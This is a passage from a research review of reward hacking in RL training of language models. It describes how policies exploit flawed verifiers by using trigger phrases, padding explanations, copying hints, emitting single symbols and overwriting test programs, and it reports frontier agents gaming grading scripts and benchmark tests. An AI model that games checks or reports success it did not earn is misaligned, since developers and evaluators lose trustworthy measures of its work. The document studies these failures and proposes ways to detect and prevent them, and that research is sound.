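Ray first tried the method on checkers with deliberate bugs. The mathematics checker accepted 83% of wrong responses and the code checker 56%. These rates depend on the planted bugs, so they don't indicate how common such bugs are. The test was more useful for showing which repairs helped. Requiring a marked final answer cut the mathematics checker's false positives from 100 to 28 out of 120 wrong responses, and comparing numbers more strictly removed the rest. For code, most of the improvement came from ignoring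 printed text and adding hidden tests.

Ray also ran existing tools on some of these inputs. *math-verify* accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten contained the correct value in a sentence but lacked the marked final answer that Ray's rule required, so a developer with a looser rule might not count them as errors. A stricter checker rejected all ten and accepted all 40 correct responses. But it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for *math-verify*, so it might reject correct answers in formats that the test didn't include. A third tool accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so a false positive rate of zero means little unless we also know how many inputs the tool could parse.

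Ray used simple search programs to exploit the checkers and didn't train a language model. The same method would suit a trained reward model, with planted errors of the types described earlier as inputs. Finding no exploits would still tell us only about the inputs tried. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that researchers had retrained to reject misleading tokens. A new search found other tokens that those judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

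### Selecting answers at test time

Picking better answers from a batch is a harder test for a scorer, because its highest scores have to be right. J is a poor guide to this ability because it depends on the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong responses, while selection depends on their ratio. That ratio is about 30 to 1 for AceMath-7B-RM and 2.5 to 1 for the language-model verifier, yet their J values differ by only 0.09. If half of a solver's responses are right, a random response that AceMath-7B-RM accepts has a 97% chance of being right, compared with 71% for the language-model verifier.

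Results with a few candidates may not hold with many. Gupta and Joshi cite theoretical work showing that the best achievable accuracy depends on how a verifier behaves at very strict thresholds, where almost no wrong response passes. Tests with few candidates can't measure behavior at those thresholds. Cobbe and colleagues found that their verifier's results began to decline beyond 400 candidates.

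Selection also leaves the solver unchanged, however many candidates the solver generates. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy learns to produce more of the wrong responses that the scorer overrates.

### Offline accuracy and training gains

In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers to compare a response with a reference answer. Their 7-billion-parameter version judged 97.5% of test responses correctly, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify. But Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify instead of Math-Verify as the training reward improved results by only 0.8 points.

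The test set partly explains this, because it included multiple-choice and classification questions, on which Math-Verify did very badly. On mathematics alone, the accuracies were 96.4% and 86.7%. Policies also adapt to their checker. Gupta and Joshi note that policies learned to put their answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for. Math-Verify then rejects fewer right answers, so a better verifier has fewer mistakes to correct.

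A less accurate scorer can even train a better policy. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that breaks its assessment into a checklist. It trained better policies than specialised reward models did, although it was less accurate on *RewardBench*. El Mansouri and colleagues' results contain a similar reversal. Besides AceMath-7B-RM, they tested a reward model with a false positive rate of 21.6% and a false negative rate of 32.4%, which gives a J of 0.46. The table shows the GSM8K accuracy of policies trained with each scorer, before any correction for the scorer's errors.

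| Policy and method | AceMath-7B-RM (J = 0.59) | Other reward model (J = 0.46) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | 70.9 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | 52.5 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | 72.4 | 76.5 |

The scorer with the lower J did better every time. Each J comes from about 1,500 answers and has a sampling margin of about 0.04, so sampling error in J doesn't explain the reversal. The altered numbers in the test may not have resembled the policies' real mistakes. AceMath-7B-RM may also have rejected correct answers in clusters, leaving many groups with no reward.

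Offline accuracy can rule out a bad scorer, but it is much less useful for choosing between two good ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it.

### Comparing trained policies fairly

A learned scorer uses compute that outcome-only training could have used for more steps or rollouts. Gupta and Joshi cite a result in which combining a rule with a model verifier added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. A fair comparison would also train with the rule alone for that longer time. The extra compute may not help much, since returns from more rollouts diminished sharply in the GSM8K experiments with injected errors, but the comparison is still needed to find out.

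On a small benchmark, a gain can look large even when the evidence for it is weak. ReCode solved ten of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME (33.3%), and outcome-only training solved eight (26.7%). In the best case for ReCode, it solved the same eight and two more. But if the two methods were equally good and only one method solved each of those two problems, it would be the same method both times in half of cases. Fan and colleagues also report that ReCode led throughout training, which is slightly better evidence, but successive checkpoints of one run are closely related. They generated a single answer to each problem by always choosing the most likely token. Averaging many sampled answers would make the score steadier, but the test would still contain only 30 problems.

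Training runs vary as well. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs with different random seeds collapsed. A researcher who ran it once would have had an even chance of missing the problem. Researchers therefore need several seeds to estimate how often a method fails, as well as its average gain.

The choice of model may matter even more. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. One study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which have a J of 0 and so should not improve it. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo2 models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gain mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

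Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that GRPO's limit on the size of each update amplifies habits the model already has. Another is contamination, meaning the model saw the test problems in its earlier training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third explanation is that stronger models can benefit from random rewards regardless of model family.

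A large gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a reward works. A random-reward baseline shows how much of the gain occurs without information about correctness. A second baseline should reward only the format of the answer, because the method of extracting answers can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. ReCode's mathematics experiments used this model with MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. Its comparison with outcome-only training is more reliable evidence than its gain over the starting model, because both trained policies had the same prior exposure to the test problems.

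### Checks kept out of training

The strongest test uses a check that never contributed to the reward. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the first and last checkpoints with the training verifier and with a separate panel of verifiers, then calculating

`share of gain confirmed = gain according to the panel / gain according to the training verifier`

Suppose the training verifier's average score rises from 0.50 to 0.80 while the panel's rises from 0.48 to 0.57. The panel then confirms 30% of the gain (0.09 of 0.30). A negative ratio would mean that the policy got worse by the panel's standard while its training reward rose. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both gains, because the ratio becomes unstable when the training verifier's gain is small.

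*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training reward with held-out accuracy when coding tests accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while held-out accuracy changed by 0.20. The share of reward that went to wrong programs didn't grow in any of the three model families, which fits the prediction for a positive J. The theory also predicts that this share shrinks, but it shrank in only one family.

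The average result did not show that nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance from a small sample of programs. Results for each problem can reveal this kind of damage. In another case from the review, three models trained on their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained only 0.7%, although their average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

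A second judge may not be an independent check, because a policy can exploit both judges if they share a weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that fooled both the judge used in training and the stronger judge used to evaluate them. Hidden tests, formal proofs and human review are more useful checks because they are less likely to repeat a language model's mistakes.

### A checklist for reporting results

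Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for work on imperfect verifiers. A shortened version, with compute added, would ask researchers to report:

- the verifier's exact version and settings, the share of responses it can't parse, and the separate grader used for the final evaluation
- false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own rollouts at the start and end of training, with margins of error
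- results on inputs designed to mislead the verifier
- accuracy according to a trusted check alongside the training reward, for both the best and the final checkpoint
- results from several seeds and more than one model family, for single and repeated attempts
- baselines with random rewards, format-only rewards and outcome-only rewards, at equal compute
- tests on problems newer than the model's training data, with results for each problem
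- an audit of the reference labels, along with the code and individual verdicts

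## How policies learn to exploit a reward model's errors

A policy can exploit its scorer only if the scorer accepts some kind of wrong response and the policy sometimes produces it. When both hold, GRPO trains the policy to produce such responses more often.

### From one accepted error to a habit

Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a hard problem. All eight are wrong, but the scorer accepts one because it ends with a confident check of its own arithmetic. That attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. The update makes both the accepted solution and confident checks in general more likely. Because the same weights answer every problem, these checks also become more common on other problems. More groups of attempts then contain them, so more updates reinforce them.

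On an easy problem with six correct attempts, one rejected attempt and the same accepted error, the error's advantage is only 0.38. Accepted errors therefore gain most on problems the policy can't yet solve. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the experiment with incomplete coding tests, 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one program that passed those tests had none that also passed a more thorough set. All the positive advantage in those groups went to programs that failed the thorough tests.

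Growth stops when the scorer accepts nearly everything, because groups with equal rewards give no signal.

An accepted error doesn't necessarily displace correct answers. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from the known solution to the problem of maximising reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

`new probability ∝ starting probability · e^(reward/β)`

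Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Two responses with the same reward keep the same relative odds. A policy that starts with 20% correct answers, 2% accepted errors and 78% rejected errors would end up with about 91% correct answers and 9% accepted errors. Real training updates shared weights in small steps, often with little or no penalty, so the ratio of correct answers to accepted errors can shift either way.

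Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when that shift does harm. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). Reward rises while correctness falls whenever

`p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)`

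For example, if the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 20% to 40%, the share of all responses that are both accepted and correct falls from 40% to 36%.

They also derive a condition for q to grow. Let G, H and N stand for correct, accepted wrong and rejected responses, and let each s be the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of that group fastest. Then q grows when

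`(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² > 0`

The first term is positive when learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones also teaches the policy to favour accepted errors over correct responses. For example, if concise solutions are more often correct than rambling ones, and the accepted errors are shorter still, learning to be concise would favour the accepted errors most. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so errors that are already common tend to gain more. The condition applies only to the policy at one moment, so growth can stop or reverse as the policy changes.

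### The errors a policy can reach

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested different errors by adding them to a perfect checker. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for 500 steps with 256 rollouts each. The table gives the percentage of test sums each model got right in a single attempt. Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% right.

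| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The last two faults give the same reward for a single word, so the size of the reward can't explain why their effects differ. The difference comes from what the model tends to write after each word. A model that opens with "Certainly" usually goes on to do the sum properly, and it stops improving once the checker accepts everything. A model that writes "python" produces something like a program and then makes up the output, because it can't run code.

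Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger. This is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. They then trained OLMo separately on each of 51 short phrases, with a checker that accepted any response containing the phrase. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Phrase that the checker accepts | Responses containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final share correct |
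|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The last two phrases appear in equally poor answers, but only the one that was common at the start ruined the policy, which ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the sum. "Let me verify" faded from the responses, presumably because the policy learned to solve the sums in other ways first. All 51 phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of responses at the start, so the experiment provides little evidence about very rare triggers. With 256 rollouts per step, a pattern in 5% of responses appears about 13 times in every step, while a pattern in one of every 10,000 responses appears about that often in the whole run.

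How reliably the trigger earns a reward matters too. When the checker accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the fault. Correct answers always earned the reward, so they had an advantage over a trick that worked half the time.

The same fault can be harmless to another policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and it learned about as well as with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi report a similar dependence on the starting policy when models could overwrite the program that tested them. Two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone, and their true performance stalled. In another arm, six models first learned from worked solutions, only 1.2% of which contained such hacking. Two of the six then began hacking within 100 steps,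 and their true performance collapsed.

A checker that makes fewer errors can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted answers close to the right one and changed it to accept close answers on only one side. It then accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but the policies trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because one-sided errors train a policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

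### Errors that work on many problems

An error that the verifier accepts on many problems has another way to spread. Suppose a policy gives the same wrong answer to many problems, and the verifier accepts it on a share u of them. Let V be the share of all responses that the verifier accepts. Without division by the standard deviation, the wrong answer gets an advantage of 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where it doesn't. The average is

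`u · (1 − V) − (1 − u) · V = u − V`

When V is 0.4, training pushes up the probability of an error that works on 60% of problems (u = 0.6). If V later reaches 0.8, training pushes the probability of the same error down. This simple version assumes that the policy makes the error equally often on every problem and that all problems influence each other equally. Li and colleagues replace u with a share weighted by where the policy makes the error and how strongly the problems influence each other. Their version still covers only part of the change in probabilities, so it describes a tendency and can't be used as a forecast.

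One experiment tested the idea with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits. The task has 64 problems and 100 possible answers, few enough to calculate every probability exactly. The verifier accepted one wrong answer per problem, and the experiment varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer. When few problems shared each one, training reduced the wrong answers' share of the probability given to accepted answers from about 0.13 to 0.025, and final accuracy was 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, that share averaged 0.16, with large differences between runs, and accuracy was 84.0%. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer affected the results.

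This affects which errors are worth fixing. In another experiment, the verifier accepted two wrong answers on each of 64 problems, one shared by all the problems and one different for each. One patch removed the shared error and another removed the 64 separate ones, so both eliminated the same number of mistakes. At the learning rate a developer would have chosen based on the verifier's reward, fixing the shared error gave 98.7% true accuracy and fixing the separate ones gave 90.9%. At a learning rate three times higher, the gap was 38 points, with a 95% interval of 22 to 55. The verifier's average reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it did not reveal the difference.

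The 8-point gap at the lower learning rate is weaker evidence for an effect of parameter sharing than the 38-point gap at the higher rate. Policies with separate parameters for each problem had a gap of 6 points, which sharing can't explain. Subtracting those 6 points leaves about 2 points, and possibly none, that sharing could explain at the lower rate, compared with about 32 at the higher rate.

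In an extreme case, Moya and colleagues trained a language model of 0.5 billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to a rule, using a verifier that checks only the last two digits. Every prompt includes a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong, so copying the hint always passes. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. If training had only filtered out rejected responses, about half would have been correct. The setup makes exploitation unusually easy because the model had already learned to copy hints before GRPO and copying works on every prompt.

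By contrast, naturally incomplete coding tests inflated the training reward but barely affected held-out accuracy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks with either the original tests, about three per task, or about 105 generated ones. After 400 steps and five runs per arm, the upper bound on the drop in held-out accuracy was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point limit set in advance.

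The policy seems to have kept making its old mistakes without learning new ones. For 9 of 11 persistent kinds of error, untrained models already produced the same wrong output at least as often as the trained policy did, among programs that passed the original tests. In the largest group of confirmed errors, all 55 programs were different, so the policy wasn't relying on a single exploit. Accepted errors also didn't become more common in a run twice as long.

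Li and colleagues suggest that these errors stayed contained because each gap in the tests helped on only one task. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has measured how much the tasks shared errors. Their small model would also predict that such errors become rarer instead of staying level. The coding experiment used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger policy might find a trick that works across tasks.

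### Qualities that the scorer doesn't measure

A scorer that ignores some aspect of quality makes the same mistake on nearly every problem. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with software rules that allow or block a request. A model had to explain each decision by naming the request features that caused it, such as the user's role. There are ten features and 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features matter.

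The exact score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the named features that matter, and recall is how fully the explanation covers a set of features sufficient to determine the decision. One of the degraded verifiers checks only whether the named features are sufficient. If three features matter and an explanation names those three and five others, this verifier gives it a perfect score. The explanation's precision is only 3/8, so its exact score is about 0.55.

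A 4-billion-parameter model was trained against each verifier for 150 steps, and the exact verifier also scored every rollout. The starting score was 0.731. Where there were two runs, the table shows the first.

| Verifier used in training | Exact score afterwards | Features named, start to end | Words, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 | 5.3 → 3.9 | 65 → 54 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.667 | 6.0 → 7.5 | 65 → 57 |
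| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 | 70 → 60 |
| Allow-or-block decision only | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 | 73 → 54 |
| Exact, but with one rule missing | 0.875 | 5.0 → 3.3 | 62 → 41 |
| Language model identifying the features | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 70 → 51 |

The policy learned to pad its explanations when trained with either of the two verifiers that ignored unnecessary features. On held-out rules, the sufficiency verifier gave the padded explanations a score of 0.940, while their true score was 0.667. The verifier that checked only the decision provided no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps, because nearly every response had the right decision. The verifier with a missing rule gave wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO relies mostly on ranking.

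Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues estimated that the sufficiency verifier would prefer the worse of two explanations 20.8% of the time, and that the verifier that checked only decisions would do so 50.4% of the time. After adjusting for steps without a signal, they found that overly generous verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as overly strict ones with the same rate of ranking errors.

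The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Sufficiency training lowered the exact score by 0.218 relative to exact training in the original experiments, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten runs with a second implementation. A more capable policy can be better at exploiting the same verifier. In one of these comparisons, more preliminary training raised a model's starting score from 0.672 to 0.764 and increased the drop from sufficiency training from 0.017 to 0.087.

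Open-ended tasks leave more room for this kind of error. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer medical and science questions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that question. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used three frontier models as an independent panel.

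Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit. Their exploitation rate is the weighted share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

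In a test before training, the weak judge wrongly credited only 10.3% of medical criteria, but its errors made up a much larger share of the criteria the policy newly learned to satisfy. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or was on the right topic but missed the specific point. A better judge can't correct for what a rubric leaves out. Gupta and Joshi report that on 78.4% of prompts, judges that didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answer to the answer from the model trained with the strong judge.

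### Generative and discriminative scorers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared ways of scoring answers when training a policy on mathematics. A rule checked each answer first, and a 1.5-billion-parameter generative verifier rechecked those the rule rejected. Fine-tuning this verifier raised its recall on the rejected answers from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But around step 450, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish.

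The policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier reached a best average score of 55.6 over six benchmarks, barely above the 55.0 from the rule alone. The policy trained with the verifier that hadn't been fine-tuned scored 57.3 and didn't exploit it, even though that verifier was less accurate. That verifier still isn't safe from exploitation, because in a separate test it accepted 23.6% of empty symbols, not much less than the 29.5% for the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies weren't strong enough to find the weakness.

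Huang and colleagues then trained a policy with xVerify-3B-Ia, a discriminative verifier. The verifier's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training, and the policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose to 21.7%. The verifier had accepted at most 1.1% of misleading answers of each main kind. A version with 0.5 billion parameters was equally resistant, so size doesn't explain the advantage. They argue that misleading text can influence a generative verifier's reasoning before it reaches a verdict. Differences in training data could also explain the result, which comes from a single training run.

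Policies have also exploited other discriminative models, including Cooper's VerifyRM when it stayed fixed and Fan and colleagues' CRPL model when its score had no gate. In a case Gupta and Joshi describe, using a process reward model to supply the outcome reward lowered a policy's GSM8K accuracy from 71.1% to 31.2%. Another process reward model resisted gradient-based attacks, but a policy still learned to exploit it.

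A scorer that doesn't write out its reasoning therefore avoids one weakness, but a policy may still be able to exploit it. A discriminative verifier that compares a short answer with a key has a much narrower task than a reward model that judges a whole plan.

### What flawed examples need to cover

In a training set, covering the errors that the policy can reach matters more than the number of flawed examples. Ten thousand different arithmetic errors won't help much if the scorer already rejects them and the policy is starting to open every response with a phrase that raises its score. The most urgent errors to include are those that the policy already makes, that the scorer reliably accepts, and that occur across many problems.

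A developer can look for a scorer's errors by sampling responses with the same prompts and settings that training will use, and keeping those that the scorer accepts but a trusted check rejects. Grouping these responses by pattern instead of by problem shows which errors recur. The sample has to be fairly large, because if a pattern appears in one response in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At that rate, a run of 128,000 rollouts, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, would contain about 128 responses with the pattern.

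The examples also have to isolate the error. If the negatives open with "Certainly", some correct responses should too. To address padding, the dataset should pair a complete explanation with the same explanation plus irrelevant additions. If missing steps are the only flaw in the negatives, the scorer could learn that longer explanations are better, which would make padding worse.

There is some direct evidence that targeted examples help during reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi report that retraining a judge to reject misleading tokens cut the average number of false positives in policy training from 655 to 42 over ten runs. It also prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives across two datasets. New searches could still fool the retrained judges, but the retraining had covered enough of the errors this policy could find to prevent those collapses. The experiment used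 only one pairing of policy and judge.

That coverage can run out when a stronger policy, a longer run or a different starting dataset brings new errors within reach. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies never exploited two of them and began exploiting the other six between steps 68 and 478, so a test that stopped after 50 steps would have found no exploitation.

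### Warning signs

No single sign is reliable, and most have both a clear example and a counterexample.

| Warning sign | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while an independent check stalls or falls | The weak medical judge's reward kept rising after HealthBench scores peaked | The check may miss the same fault |
| Reward jumps or quickly approaches its maximum | The surge near step 450 with the fine-tuned generative verifier | An easy task can produce the same curve |
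| Responses suddenly get much shorter or longer | The collapse to a few words that led to Master-RM | Padded explanations became slightly shorter |
| One phrase or habit spreads | Python-like code in the arithmetic experiments | The 55 wrong programs accepted by leaky tests were all different |
| A stronger judge rejects more of the newly earned credit | The rise from 39% to 65% on medical questions | The stronger judge may have its own blind spots |

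An independent check can miss a problem even when it measures the right thing on average. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the padded explanations on real access rules. The model trained on sufficiency named nearly every feature and tied for the lowest precision. It still had the highest combined score of any model they compared, so anyone watching only that score would have chosen it.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that doesn't need a panel of judges. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and then they measure how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without the rubric:

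`gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same with the rubric`

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write as if it could see the rubric. With weak judges, the gap stopped improving midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the weak judges' own reward continued to rise. In all four main runs, its correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. Because the gap depends on the rubric, it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

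Moya and colleagues prove that people can't in general tell from a training record of prompts, responses, verdicts and gradients alone whether accepted responses are wrong, because the record would look exactly the same if they were all correct. A sudden change in length is suspicious only because people already know something about what a correct response should look like.

Developers therefore need to check some accepted responses by other means. If 5% are wrong, checking 100 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one error. Moya and colleagues also used such checks to correct training. Their method adjusts each update to make the detected errors less likely while changing the growth in total acceptance as little as possible. In the digit task, this raised correctness from 2.2% to 97.2% when they checked every accepted response, and to 95.2% when they checked a quarter.

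Occasionally using a perfect verifier also helps, but how often it is needed depends on the error. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one every tenth step let policies that would have plateaued keep learning, though more slowly. Preventing the "python" collapse required one every second step. In most cases the policy still produced the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

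### Reward hacking in frontier models

Frontier models also exploit weak graders. In a benchmark reported by Gupta and Joshi, 13 frontier models working as agents with tools exploited the grading scripts between 0% and 22.3% of the time, depending on the model. Making the graders harder to exploit cut the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the share of tasks the models completed.

Coding tests can often be exploited. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. An automated attacker, allowed several attempts, found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of them. On a logic benchmark, one model trained with reinforcement learning skipped the general rule on up to 74% of hard tasks and listed the answer for each example instead. The checker looked only at the predicted answers, so it accepted these lists as well as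 general rules.

These figures come from particular tests and don't show how often the same models exploit rewards during training or in ordinary use. Gupta and Joshi's review covers studies published up to September 2026, so the rates also don't apply to models released later that autumn.
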